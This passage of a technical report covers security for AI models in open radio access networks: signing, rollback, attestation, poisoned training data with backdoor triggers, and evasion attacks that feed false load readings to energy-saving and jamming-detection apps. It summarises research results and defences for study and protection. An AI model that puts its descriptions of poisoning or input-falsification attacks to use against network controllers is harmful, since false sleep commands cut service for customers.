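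The operator then tests the package for known vulnerabilities, and the supplier has to fix any it finds (PKG-7a to PKG-7c). After that, the operator signs both the package and the supplier's signature and stores the result in a catalogue. PKG-8 ties each package to one operator, so a copy prepared for one company should not run at another even though the supplier's certificate is valid. At deployment, the O-Cloud checks both signatures (REQ-SEC-OCLOUD-PKG-1) and checks the package for changes (OCLOUD-PKG-2).

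An attacker who steals the supplier's signing key can produce a convincing package, but it cannot run until the operator has accepted and signed it. How much this helps depends on what the operator checks before signing. If a script signs every package with a valid supplier signature, the operator's signature adds no protection against a stolen key.

PKG-9 weakens the scheme slightly. It requires signatures to be renewed before the certificate expires, but lets the operator ignore the supplier's signature if the operator's own is valid. This is practical when a supplier has gone out of business, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that the server checks both signatures at deployment. An operator that relied on its own signature could also keep deploying a package after learning that someone had stolen the supplier's key.

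### What a running application may do

A valid package still has to get an identity before it can do anything. ETSI describes the registration of an xApp step by step:

1. The operator's provisioning system gives the xApp the address of the faster RIC, a root certificate and an initial credential, such as an access token.
2. The xApp opens a protected connection and uses the root certificate to check that it has reached the real RIC.
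3. It generates a private and a public key, and sends the RIC the credential and a request for a certificate.
4. The RIC checks the credential, creates an identifier for this running copy of the xApp and makes the xApp prove that it holds the private key.
5. The operator's certificate authority issues a certificate with the identifier inside it, and the RIC passes the certificate to the xApp.

From then on, the xApp and the RIC authenticate each other whenever the xApp makes a request. The private key does not have to leave the application, and the operator must keep security logs for each xApp and rApp (REQ-SEC-SLM-TESS-4), so an investigator can find out which one sent a command. The certificate identifies a running copy of an application, but it does not show which model that copy has loaded, because none of the registration steps involves a hash of the model.

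The RIC also limits what each xApp may do. It can hide some of its services from an xApp, restrict which base stations' data the xApp can read, and accept control requests only from authorised xApps and for a specific scope. Even with these permissions, the energy-saving xApp could put every permitted cell to sleep at noon, so the operator also needs a guard rail.

The faster RIC has to check that an xApp has permission to issue a command before sending the command out. ETSI's summary of protections for this RIC lists no authorisation method for time-critical connections such as those to the base station. IPsec confirms that a command comes from the RIC, but not that the xApp behind it had permission to issue it.

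Under REQ-SEC-LCM-SD-5 and SD-6, the application itself compares its use of computing resources with its quota and alerts the SMO if they do not match. This can catch a software fault, but a malicious application would not send the alert, so the server has to measure resource use independently.

### Third-party access to the slower RIC

An rApp acts more slowly than an xApp but can affect more of the network. The slower RIC's R1 services include those related to A1, O1 and O2, and those for training and deploying models. Depending on its permissions, an rApp could influence which policies are sent to a faster RIC, how equipment is configured or how the servers are used. It also runs inside the management system, which the operator most needs to protect.

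ETSI requires the slower RIC to authorise requests from rApps (REQ-SEC-NonRTRIC-2) and to give each rApp a unique identifier that attackers cannot easily guess (NonRTRIC-9 and NonRTRIC-10). The controls are less consistent than those for xApps. The clause on the slower RIC makes it optional for the framework to support TLS on the R1 interface ("may", SEC-CTL-NonRTRIC-3), but the clause on R1 itself requires support ("shall be supported", SEC-CTL-R1-1). An operator should insist on TLS support. ETSI leaves the registration of rApps to another specification.

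Newer work by the alliance fills some of these gaps. Version 14 of the requirements, from February 2026, added rules on rApps' access to data, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025*. The same release covered access tokens, the digital passes that an application presents with each request. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, so a stolen one works until it expires. The alliance's protocol specification now supports expiry times for tokens, and a separate study examines the certificates that rApps would need before the system could bind a token to its holder. A thief cannot use a bound token without the matching private key.

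Two legitimate rApps can also conflict. For example, one might put cells to sleep to save energy while another wakes them to improve coverage. In July 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE published its first technical report on conflicts between R1 services, covering how to detect them and decide which request should take priority. The report makes recommendations, so an operator running rApps from several suppliers currently has to set its own priorities.

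### A worked example of signing a model

Suppose the energy-saving application uses a simple model that forecasts the load on a booster cell as 0.8 times the present load plus 0.2 times the load at the same hour last week. The cell may sleep if the forecast is below 20%. The model needs three files. The first holds the weights, 0.8 and 0.2, the second is a configuration file with the 20% threshold, and the third contains the preprocessing code that turns raw counts from the base station into percentages.

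The supplier computes a hash of each file: h₁ = H(weights), h₂ = H(configuration) and h₃ = H(preprocessing). It writes the model's name and version, the three file names and their hashes in a list M. It then signs the list with its private key, giving the signature s = Sign(private key, M).

Before loading the model, the server uses the supplier's public key to check that s is a valid signature on M. It then hashes the three files it has and compares the results with the hashes in M. It needs both steps because a server that checked only the signature could accept a genuine list and still load files that did not match it.

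A cell has a load of 50% now and had a load of 60% at this hour last week. The forecast is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52%, so the cell stays on. If an attacker changes the first weight from 0.8 to 0.1, the forecast falls to 5 + 12 = 17%, and the cell would switch to sleep mode with half its capacity in use. But the change also alters the hash of the weights file, so the server does not load it. If the attacker also puts the new hash in the list, the list's signature check fails, because the attacker does not have the private key needed to sign the list again.

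Suppose the supplier signed only the weights and the configuration. The preprocessing code divides the number of radio blocks in use by the number available, which is 100. An attacker changes the 100 to 300, so the model receives loads of 16.7% and 20% instead of 50% and 60%, and forecasts 17.3%. The cell sleeps, as it did when the attacker altered a weight, but every check on the signed files passes.

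ETSI's package rules prevent this if the preprocessing code is in the package, since PKG-4 requires a signature on every file. The danger remains when part of the calculation is outside the package, such as in a script written by the operator or a library that the server downloads separately. The O-RAN ALLIANCE identified such dependencies as a threat in its February 2026 study of AI security, and added checks on them to its requirements in the same release.

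The server needs a planned fallback when it refuses a model, as it does when somebody pauses one. ETSI requires the O-Cloud platform to remain in its initial working state if an update to its own software fails (REQ-SEC-OCLOUD-SU-5). ETSI's 2025 rules for application updates have no equivalent requirement. Version 15 of the alliance's document strengthens the rules on failed updates and extends them to applications.

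### Old versions and retired applications

A model's signature remains valid after a newer version is released, so an intruder can reinstall the old version without the supplier's private key. Suppose version 5 of an energy-saving model dates from before a stadium opened, and version 6 learned from traffic on match days. If an intruder replaces version 6 with version 5, the server finds a valid signature and matching hashes, and the old model switches the booster cells beside the stadium to sleep mode before a match.

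A version rule prevents this. The server stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. This works only if the version number is in the signed list, where an attacker cannot change it, and the stored number is kept where the attacker cannot reset it.

ETSI has stricter rollback rules for the O-Cloud than for applications. The O-Cloud "shall prevent" unauthorised rollback of its own software to a vulnerable version (REQ-SEC-OCLOUD-SU-6), but ETSI only recommends that applications "should" have protection from downgrade attacks (REQ-SEC-ALM-SU-3). The models that decide which cells sleep therefore get the weaker protection. The testing rules had a similar emphasis in July 2025, when the O-RAN ALLIANCE added a test for unauthorised rollback to the O-Cloud part of its test specification (*60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025*).

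Strict version rules block one of the best repairs for a bad update, which is going back to an earlier version. If version 6 puts the wrong cells to sleep, the control room will want version 5 back at once, but the rule will prevent it. The supplier could sign the old weights again as version 7, but only if somebody with access to the signing key is available when the fault occurs. It is better to arrange rollback in advance. ETSI's rule for the O-Cloud prohibits only unauthorised rollback, so an operator could apply the same principle to models, name the people who may approve a return to an older version and keep one tested version ready for them.

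Retired applications raise the same problem. When removing an application, an operator must revoke its certificates, tokens and identifiers (REQ-SEC-ALM-DECOM-3) and produce a report of the removal (DECOM-1). The operator should also archive the old software (DECOM-2). The archive helps investigators reconstruct an incident months later, but it also holds old packages with genuine signatures. Servers therefore need to check that the certificate is still valid, as well as that the signature is correct. They also need a rule for when they cannot reach the list of revoked certificates. Refusing every package is safer against an attacker but could block a legitimate repair during an outage.

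According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, its onboarding service has checked since July 2026 whether a package is in use before deleting it, which avoids removing software that a live application still needs. But ETSI's three requirements for removing an application do not cover the state the network is left in. Removing the energy-saving xApp at night could therefore leave cells stuck in sleep mode, just as quarantining it could.

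### Models poisoned before signing

An attacker who can change the training data can compromise a model without touching the finished version. The poisoned data can give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally except when it meets a pattern the attacker chose. For example, the energy-saving model might forecast load correctly on every ordinary night but predict an empty cell whenever three neighbouring cells report exactly 37% load. If the supplier unknowingly signs this model, every later signature check will pass, because the check only confirms that the model has not changed since it was signed.

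The tests in ETSI's package rules are unlikely to find a backdoor in a model. The supplier's certification tests and the operator's own tests look mainly for software vulnerabilities, and the operator has to look only for known ones. A backdoor is a set of ordinary-looking numbers among the model's weights, not a programming error, and its effect appears only in tests that include the trigger.

Provenance records help with this, mostly after the event. The record must include hashes of the training data, the version of the training code and the identity of any existing model that the supplier started from. If somebody later discovers that one set of traffic data was false, the operator can find every model trained on it. Without the record, the operator couldn't tell which of the supplier's models were affected.

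The record does not prove that the data were good, and it is only as reliable as the people and systems that write it. An intruder who controls the supplier's training computers can poison the data before the system records the hash. Checking the record independently is expensive, because the operator would need the training data and enough computing power to train the model again. Even without tampering, two training runs often produce slightly different weights. Suppliers may also refuse to reveal their data sources, which can be commercially valuable or contain information about other operators' customers.

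The O-RAN ALLIANCE says it already requires a signed software bill of materials with every delivery. This document lists the software's components, so an operator can find every application that contains a library with a newly discovered flaw. It would make sense to extend the list to models and training data, because a list of software components alone will not show that a model was trained on poisoned measurements.

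ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (TR 104 106, 2025) has separate clauses on threats to xApps, rApps, machine-learning systems and the application life cycle. The clause on machine learning takes up about one page of almost 150, compared with about 13 for the O-Cloud. The O-RAN Alliance's newer versions give AI more attention. Version 8, from February 2026, added attacks that use misleading inputs to make a model err, and version 9, from July, changed the assessment method to show how much risk remains once the security requirements are in place.

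### Models that change after approval

An operator that retrains a model every week can sign each new version, but a model that learns while in use has no fixed version to sign. If an energy-saving model adjusts its weights every night, its hash changes each time. A server that checks the hash only when loading the model will miss these changes, while one that checks continuously will raise an alarm after every legitimate change.

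The operator can avoid this by letting one copy of the model learn in a test environment while an unchanging copy controls the cells. At regular intervals, the operator tests the updated copy, signs it with its own key and puts it into service as a new version. The model in use is therefore always somewhat out of date, and the operator needs a test good enough to justify the signature. The delay between versions should matter little for energy saving, because traffic patterns usually change over weeks, but it would matter much more for a model that has to adapt to radio interference within seconds.

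If a model must learn while in use, the operator can sign the starting weights and the training code, and save the weights regularly so that it can restore an earlier version. The operator can also limit how far the weights may move from their approved values. These measures do not show that the latest weights are good, because an attacker who feeds the model false measurements can still change it gradually within the limits. The operator then has to rely more on guard rails that check each decision.

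Models also reach a running network by routes other than the original package. The R1 interface has services for training, finding and deploying models, and in July 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE added a use case for storing them. In February it had defined a service for managing models over A1. These services make sense because an operator should be able to replace a small model without reinstalling a large application. But ETSI's package rules protect only the contents of the package, so they don't cover a model that the application fetches after it starts. TLS protects such a model in transit and confirms which server sent it, but does not show who approved it. The model therefore needs its own signature, version number and provenance record.

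### Attesting what is running

Signature checks depend on the server that runs them, so an intruder who controls the server can turn them off. Attestation lets another machine check what software the server is running.

The process starts with a root of trust, usually a protected chip, which the operator has to trust because nothing else checks it. When the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it, and the chip adds the hash to a running record. In simplified form, the new value is H(old value, hash of the next layer). Software can add to the record but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a compromised application cannot erase the evidence of what loaded before it. The chip signs the record together with a random number chosen by the machine requesting the report, which prevents an intruder from replaying an earlier good report.

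ETSI requires that an application can be attested through the whole chain, from the hardware through the virtualisation layer to the application (REQ-SEC-OCLOUD-COT-2), but only recommends the remote attestation service that would do this. Under SEC-CTL-OCLOUD-COT-3, the service should collect measurements from the servers, compare them with an approved list and record the result. It should also cover the applications. If a server has no suitable hardware, ETSI allows a root of trust in software. A software root of trust is cheaper and works on older machines, but an intruder with enough control of the machine may be able to alter it.

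For the energy-saving application, the chain has to include the model. Many systems measure the program when it starts but not the data files it opens later, such as the model's weights. The application or the server would have to hash the weights when loading them and add the result to the record. Even then, attestation only shows what the server loaded, and would not detect an intruder who later changed the weights in memory. More frequent measurements reduce that gap but use processing time, which is scarce on a controller that has to respond in under a second.

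A server can hash even a large model in seconds, but maintaining the list of approved hashes takes more work. An operator that retrains 50 models every week has to approve 2,600 new hashes a year and get each one to the attestation service before the model goes live. If a hash arrives late, healthy servers fail the check. The operator also has to decide what a failure should trigger. For an energy-saving application, it would be safer to block new sleep commands and wake the cells before isolating the application.

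### Newer AI requirements and how anyone tests them

ETSI's 2025 text has no separate clause on AI. The O-RAN ALLIANCE added requirements on AI and machine learning in version 12, published by July 2025, and more in version 14, including continuous security monitoring of AI. An overview by the alliance lists 14 mandatory items under AI security. Several are clearly relevant here, such as model integrity, model access control, secure data sources and poisoning prevention.

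Other items on the list are particular techniques, and it is less clear why every product should need them. They include explainable models, ensembles (which combine several models) and differential privacy, which adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one record in its training data. Noise usually makes a model less accurate, and an ensemble is generally harder to explain than a single simple model. A model that forecasts the total load on a cell may not need all three. An operator would learn more by asking a supplier which techniques it used, against which threat and with what loss of accuracy, than by asking whether the product complies.

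Independent security certification has started with the radio unit, for which the O-RAN ALLIANCE introduced a certificate in July 2026. Outside laboratories run a selected set of tests for it. The alliance's plans for 2026 also covered the distributed unit and the SMO but did not mention the faster RIC or individual applications, so an operator buying an xApp has to do much of the checking itself. The February 2026 edition of the general security tests also dropped its section on deploying application images, as part of changes the alliance describes as simplification or consolidation.

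The alliance has also assessed its specifications against a US government model for "zero trust", in which systems check every request, including those from inside the network. It reports that as of March 2026 the specifications reach the "Initial" level, the second of four. The rating concerns what the documents require, so a network built from compliant parts could still have poor permissions or stolen keys. US federal agencies may soon rely on these documents more directly. *Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes how parts that conform to the alliance's security specifications support NIST's general cybersecurity framework.

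### Shared models in the 5G core

The 5G core, which connects customers and manages their sessions, has its own arrangements for sharing models. 3GPP defines an analytics function for the core (NWDAF) and divides it into a part that trains models and a part that uses them to make predictions. An operator may have several of each, from different vendors, so the part that makes predictions often has to fetch a model from elsewhere.

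An analytics function needs an access token from the core's registry of functions to retrieve a trained model. The function that trains models can also publish a list of the vendors whose analytics functions may retrieve them. The list is useful because one vendor's software may not be able to run another's model, and it also protects the vendor's investment. A data repository in the core can store trained models. 3GPP's 5G security specification, TS 33.501, provides for encrypting them there, so that access to the repository is not enough to read a model.

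These rules mainly protect models from theft and unauthorised use, while the O-RAN package rules mainly protect the network from altered software. Both are necessary, but neither detects a model that was poisoned during training. An authorised analytics function with a valid token would fetch and decrypt a poisoned model just as it would a good one. The internet draft *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025) notes that the security and privacy problems of 3GPP's newer AI applications still need to be identified.

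Open radio networks will face the same problem as the core network as they begin to store models separately from applications. If several rApps share a store, the operator has to control who may fetch a model and, more importantly for the network's safety, who may replace one. A single altered model could reach every application that uses it, so the operator should grant write access to the store much more rarely than read access.

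## Experiments that feed false measurements to network models

False measurements can reach a network model even when the model is signed and the link is encrypted. *Bridging the Security Gap* (2025) gives an example involving phones that move between cells. A phone measures the signals around it and sends the results to its base station over an encrypted connection. If an attacker nearby transmits as a fake base station, the phone includes the fake signal in its report. The real base station accepts the report because it came unaltered from a genuine phone over the secure link, and it tells the phone to move if the fake signal looks strong enough.

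Models that control a network depend on large numbers of measurement reports. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes the data that a trained model receives so that it makes a wrong decision. Unlike poisoning a model before it is signed, this leaves the model unchanged, so it works normally again once the false data stop.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic study of the problem. The team, from Ben-Gurion University and Deutsche Telekom, attacked a traffic-steering model in the O-RAN reference software. The model picks the best cell for each phone. Open radio networks were so new that the team had to infer from design documents where the models would run. Most of the experiments that followed assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model, which few real attackers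 would have.

### An interference detector and an energy-saving function

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked one xApp and one rApp without knowing how either app's model worked internally.

The xApp detects jamming by classifying the signal from phone to base station as clean or disturbed. The base station uses the result to decide whether to adapt its transmission settings or keep them fixed. One version of the xApp reads spectrograms, pictures of a signal's strength across frequency and time, and another reads ordinary measurements such as error rate and throughput. The team tested the xApp over the air with a real jammer, open-source base station software and an open-source version of the faster RIC.

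The rApp is an energy-saving function similar to the one in the earlier examples. Its model reads the load on a coverage cell, two booster cells and their neighbours, then chooses which boosters to turn on or off. The team trained and tested the model on 40 days of load data from a real city network. To see the effect on service, they ran it on RICtest, a commercial emulator from the test-equipment company Keysight, with three coverage cells and six boosters.

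The attacker in both tests is an application that the operator has already admitted to the controller. It can see the data the target application reads and the decisions that follow, and it can write altered values into the shared data. Gajjar and colleagues assumed this write access rather than breaking in to get it. They list several ways an attacker might get it, including overly broad permissions, default passwords and a compromised supplier. In one of their scenarios the malicious rApp has a legitimate reason to write, because its job is to combine measurements for other applications.

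The attacker can train a copy of the model by watching its inputs and decisions, then use the copy to find harmful changes to the inputs. The best copy of the xApp's model agreed with the original 99.6% of the time. The attack on the xApp needed only slightly larger changes than an attack with full knowledge of the model, so keeping the original secret gave little protection. Encrypting stored models, as 3GPP provides for in the 5G core, would not prevent this kind of attack.

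### How far the readings had to move

The team limited how much the attacker could change any one input value. On inputs scaled from 0 to 1, as is common, a limit of 0.05 is 5% of the full range and 0.5 is half. The table gives results for changes that the attacker prepared in advance and applied to every input. The xApp figures are for the spectrogram version.

| Limit on each change | xApp: correct answers | rApp: wrong decisions of any kind | rApp: the wrong decision the attacker wanted |
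|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| 0.2 | 89.2% | 34.6% | 11.4% |
| 0.3 | 74.5% | 49.8% | 20.9% |
| 0.5 | 37.3% | 90.0% | 68.8% |

The xApp has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. Only the largest changes in the table pushed its accuracy below 50%. The rApp was more fragile, with a quarter of its decisions wrong at a limit of 0.1, but the attacker could reliably force a particular wrong decision only at 0.5. At that limit, a cell with a load of 70% could appear to have a load of 20%. Gajjar and colleagues call the changes to the rApp's data "subtle", but that word doesn't fit a change this large. The operator can catch such large errors with simple checks.

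Changes that the attacker calculated separately for each spectrogram did more damage. When the copy had the same design as the xApp's model, they cut accuracy to 22% at a limit of 0.1. With two larger copies, each calculation took between 1.4 and 4 seconds, which is too slow for a controller that acts within one second, so most spectrograms reached the model unaltered. Preparing the changes in advance avoids this delay, so the speed of the loop is not reliable protection. In an attack on the slower RIC, the attacker would have minutes to calculate each change.

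In the radio test, the attack made the xApp miss the jamming. The base station kept its settings fixed, transmission errors rose and throughput fell. In the emulator, false load readings caused two of the six boosters to turn off at peak time. Their users moved to the coverage cell underneath, which already had its own users, and throughput dropped suddenly.

### What training could and could not fix

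Gajjar and colleagues tested two defences that change how the model learns and add no delay once it is in service. Adversarial training adds deliberately altered examples, with the correct answers, to the training data. The team made seven altered versions of each of the 1,500 original samples, which increased the training set to 12,000. Defensive distillation trains a second model on the outputs of the first, which makes the second model's decisions less sensitive to small changes in the input.

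Distillation and adversarial training both helped somewhat. For the xApp, distillation raised the average change the attacker needed by 0.05 and adversarial training raised it by 0.16, but an average change of 0.35 still defeated adversarial training. Adversarial training also generally worked better for the rApp, although distillation protected it more against small changes.

The test probably overstates how well adversarial training works. The team generated the altered training examples with the same type of copied model that the attacker used, so the defended model had already been trained on that very attack. A real operator would not know which type of copy an attacker had trained.

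Still, forcing the attacker to make larger changes is useful if another check in the network, such as comparison with a second measurement, can catch them. Robust training can handle the small errors that no other check would notice.

### Three places where false data can enter

A false measurement can start with a phone or the radio signal, enter on the link between the base station and the controller, or appear in the database that applications share. A defence that works in one of these places may do nothing in another.

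| Defence | Phone or radio signal | Link to the controller | Shared database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and integrity protection | No, because a genuine phone can send false data | Yes, unless the attacker controls the base station or has its key | No, because the malicious application has a valid identity |
| Narrow write permissions | No | No | Yes, unless the attacker controls an application that must write |
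| Cross-checking independent measurements | Yes, if the second measurement does not come from the same phone | Yes, if the second measurement takes another route | Yes, if the second measurement bypasses the database |
| Plausibility limits | Only for impossible values or sudden jumps | Same | Same |
| Robust training | Partly, mainly for small changes | Same | Same |

*Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) studies a device that logged in properly and followed every signalling rule, but in different runs transmitted with too much power, let its timing drift or sent short bursts that the base station had not scheduled. No single measurement was enough to identify the misbehavior. For example, extra power raised the measured signal quality, but the device's own quality report barely changed and the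 error rate stayed low.

The next check was whether the measurements agreed with one another. In normal operation, fewer than 1% of samples were inconsistent. The figure rose to 9–24% with excess power, 11–41% with timing drift and 17–53% with unscheduled bursts. For the bursts, part of the evidence came from a separate radio monitor, which the misbehaving device could influence only by transmitting. An operator would need to pay for such monitors, whereas the other comparisons used data the base station already produced.

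One compromised phone has little effect on a cell's total load, but many together might have a large one. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) lists botnets of compromised phones among the threats to network models. The survey describes a proposed defence in which one xApp assesses the risk from each phone, another detects misbehaviour and an rApp manages the response. If most phones in a cell belonged to a botnet, comparing them with one another would not help, and the operator would need a measurement from the base station or the site itself.

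IPsec on the E2 interface does not stop a base station from sending false data under its own valid certificate. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), a simulated attack of this kind on a traffic-steering xApp increased the average number of phones on the malicious cell by 248.5%. When two cells attacked together, a neighbouring cell lost about half its phones.

In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) compared what false measurements could do to six kinds of control application. They rated the severity as high for two, traffic steering and energy saving. In the energy-saving case, a group of cells could switch off by mistake and leave areas without coverage. They also trained a model to detect false reports. Small changes were the hardest to detect, and the detection rate ranged from 62% to 99% depending on the size of the change and how many consecutive reports the model processed.

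*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) reported better results for a later version, with detection rates of 98–99.4% and false alarms on only 0.01–0.02% of genuine records. The system produces one record per phone per second, so fifty phones produce 4.32 million records a day, and even a 0.01% rate means about 430 false alarms a day. Dropping a single flagged record may do no harm, but an operator could not have a person review every alarm.

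The safeguards delayed the data by about 7 milliseconds with 50 phones and 77 milliseconds with 500. Both delays fit within a one-second control cycle, but if the delay kept growing at the same rate, about 6,500 phones would use up the whole second on that server. A more serious limitation is that the attacks in both studies inflated the measurements, by factors of 1.2 to 1.5. An attacker who wants a busy cell to sleep would lower its reported load instead. High detection rates for inflated values do not show how well the detector would catch that.

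The detector in the later study checks measurements as they arrive and stores those that pass in a shared database for other xApps to read. An application with write access to the database could alter the measurements after the check, and the detector would not catch the change. The researchers assume that the RIC is trustworthy and that false data come from outside, the opposite of the situation Gajjar and colleagues tested.

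Restricting write permissions is the most direct defence. An energy-saving application needs to read load measurements but has no reason to change them, so an operator can give it read-only access. Applications that must write should write to their own area, with a label showing where each value came from. They should never be able to overwrite the original measurement, so that the target application can still read it. Gajjar and colleagues also recommend auditing permissions regularly, since access that was correct at installation can become too broad later.

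Attestation helps if somebody tampers with an application after it has started. Alimohammadi and colleagues hashed the memory of a running xApp every five seconds and detected injected code in every trial. But an application that was already malicious when the operator approved it would produce the expected hash each time.

Plausibility limits require few resources and work at all three places, though they have limitations. They also catch accidents, such as the authentic but malformed input file behind one of Cloudflare's outages in 2025.

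### A busy cell, a false reading and an electricity meter

Suppose a booster cell can carry 1,000 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and the coverage cell underneath it can carry 500. The booster is carrying 700 Mbit/s, a load of 70%, and the coverage cell is carrying 200. The energy-saving function may put the booster to sleep if the booster's load is below 20% and the coverage cell has room for its traffic.

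An attacker changes the booster's load reading to 10%, or 100 Mbit/s. Together with the coverage cell's own 200 Mbit/s, this makes 300 Mbit/s, which the coverage cell can easily carry, so the function puts the booster to sleep. That would be correct if the reading were true, but customers want 900 Mbit/s and the coverage cell can carry only 500. It cannot serve the other 400 Mbit/s, or 44% of the demand.

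A range check would accept the 10% reading. A limit on sudden changes might catch a fall from 70% to 10% in one step, but the attacker could lower the reading gradually. The limit could also raise a false alarm when a stadium empties.

An electricity meter could be added that reports over a different link to a different database. Engineers have found that this booster uses 500 watts with no traffic and another 5 watts for each percentage point of load, so it should use 550 watts at a load of 10%. The meter shows 850 watts, which corresponds to a load of (850 − 500) ÷ 5 = 70%, or 60 percentage points higher. A guard rail that allows a difference of up to 15 points blocks the sleep command and alerts the control room.

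The guard rail works without identifying which reading is wrong. If the meter is faulty, the cell stays on unnecessarily and the operator pays for some extra electricity. A control loop without such a simple safe state would need a third measurement, or a person, to determine which reading is correct.

An attacker can still falsify measurements within the tolerance. A true load of just under 35% could appear as just under 20% without triggering the guard rail. The coverage cell would then face demand of almost 550 Mbit/s and fall short by up to 50 Mbit/s, compared with 400 Mbit/s before. A tighter tolerance would reduce the shortfall further, but ordinary measurement errors would then keep more cells awake.

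A second measurement is an independent check only if an intruder who can falsify the first cannot also falsify the second. Catalan-Cid, Aleixendri and colleagues (2026), in *ONDT*, built a test system with an energy-saving loop that turns boosters off according to their load and back on when users' data speeds fall too low. Using a different measurement to reverse the decision protects well against a model that forecasts badly. But both measurements pass through the same xApp and the same store, so an intruder with write access there could falsify both. The aim was to test the platform, not to resist an intruder, but an operator that copied this design should not count the two measurements as independent checks.

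Operators can also compare measurements from several radio units, as *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) recommends. If a booster in a shopping street reports almost no traffic while every cell around it is crowded, something may be wrong. Neighbouring cells sometimes differ for good reasons, so this comparison is less precise than a meter on the cell itself. It also fails if the attacker controls the software that collects data from all the units.

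The guard rail should read the second measurement directly, whatever its source, and compare the two measurements just before the command goes out. A check where data enter the database does not protect against changes made inside it.

### What defences cost in energy

A defence that uses more electricity than the energy-saving function saves would defeat the function's purpose. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the electricity used by one defence against poisoned training data. The defence does not protect against evasion, and the team tested it on a standard collection of small photographs instead of network measurements, so the results are only a rough guide to how much electricity protecting an xApp or rApp would use.

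The defence splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. A few poisoned samples can then corrupt only a few of the models. Accuracy was about 80% with 15 parts but fell to about 50% with 500, because each model had so little data to learn from. Using 500 parts also took over 200 watt-hours more energy, an increase of more than 10%. The proportion of poisoned data made no clear difference to energy use.

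Two hundred watt-hours is very little energy for a mobile network. If the booster in the example used 400 watts less while asleep, it would save that much in half an hour, and one trained model can serve many cells. The loss of accuracy matters far more, because a model that is often wrong will waste energy or put the wrong cells to sleep.

Some defences could use more energy than this experiment suggests. Losada and colleagues compared two strengths of the same defence, so the difference of 200 watt-hours doesn't include all the energy the defence uses. With 15 models, the operator also has to run all 15 for every decision for as long as the application is in use. Adversarial training doesn't add computation to each decision, but the eightfold larger training set that Gajjar and colleagues used requires about eight times the computation for each pass through the data, every time the operator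 retrains. Cross-checking a load reading against a meter takes one subtraction and one division, and most of its cost is in installing and maintaining the meter.

### From the laboratory to a commercial network

The experiments are worth taking seriously because the interference test used real radio signals, the energy-saving model learned from a real city's traffic, and the attacker did not need to know how either model worked. Gajjar and colleagues also point to an audit of the O-RAN community's software that found passwords written into the code and unchecked inputs. The number of possible targets is growing too. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (Liang and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry forecast of about 1.3 million Open RAN base stations by the end of the decade.

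The researchers assumed that the attacker had already completed the most important step, getting a malicious application with write permission into the controller. They built the target applications themselves from published designs, and the energy-saving test covered nine emulated cells. A commercial operator might have a rule that keeps boosters on at peak time whatever the model recommends, and that rule alone would have prevented the loss of throughput in the emulator.

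The defences may also work less well outside the laboratory. Ganiuly and colleagues kept their devices still in a room shielded from interference, and the emulator that Alimohammadi and colleagues used did not model radio effects. Phones in moving cars and behind buildings will produce more measurements that look inconsistent even when there is no attack. Attackers can also adapt. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* describes an experiment in which detection models failed completely after the attacker changed the timing of the attack.

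In *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026) matched the threats in O-RAN specifications with published experiments. They found little or no experimental work on the dozens of threats listed for the distributed unit, the SMO and the O-Cloud. The slower RIC and the rApps run inside the SMO, so there is little evidence of how hard it would be for an intruder to gain write access there.

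The experiments are therefore strong evidence that these models cannot withstand false inputs, but weak evidence about how often anyone could supply them. An operator can learn more about how easily false inputs could be supplied by trying to write to the shared data from an ordinary application account. It can also replay its own traffic records in an emulator, with some load readings lowered, and count how many wrong sleep commands get past the guard rail.

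## The Rogers outage of 2022 and the loss of the management network

An override works only if the person using it can still reach the equipment. On 8 July 2022 an engineer at Rogers, one of Canada's largest operators, made a configuration change that took down its mobile, internet and home phone services across the country. The change, part of a plan Rogers had approved, also cut staff off from the routers they needed to repair. Although no AI caused the outage, the case matters for autonomous networks because anyone switching off a malfunctioning control loop needs the same access that Rogers' engineers lost.

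The fullest account of the outage is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the telecom regulator, the CRTC. The published version has many redactions, but Rogers' filings fill some of the gaps.

### A deleted filter and a flood of routes

Rogers carried its mobile and fixed traffic over one core network, a set of large routers that pass data between regions and to the internet. Distribution routers connected the customers' networks to this core. The change on 8 July was part of the sixth of seven phases of a core upgrade, and the first five had gone well.

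Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes to the addresses they can reach, and the full internet list contains hundreds of thousands of them. Within its network, Rogers used another routing protocol, Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), which gives routers a shared map and is meant for far fewer routes. A filter on the distribution routers limited which routes passed from BGP into OSPF.

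At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, the engineer deleted the filter from the first distribution router. According to Xona, staff wanted to clean up the configuration files. The router's standard settings then let the full list of internet routes into OSPF. Three distribution routers passed them to the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing capacity and crashed. The first failures came within two minutes, and by 4:58 the routes had reached every core router.

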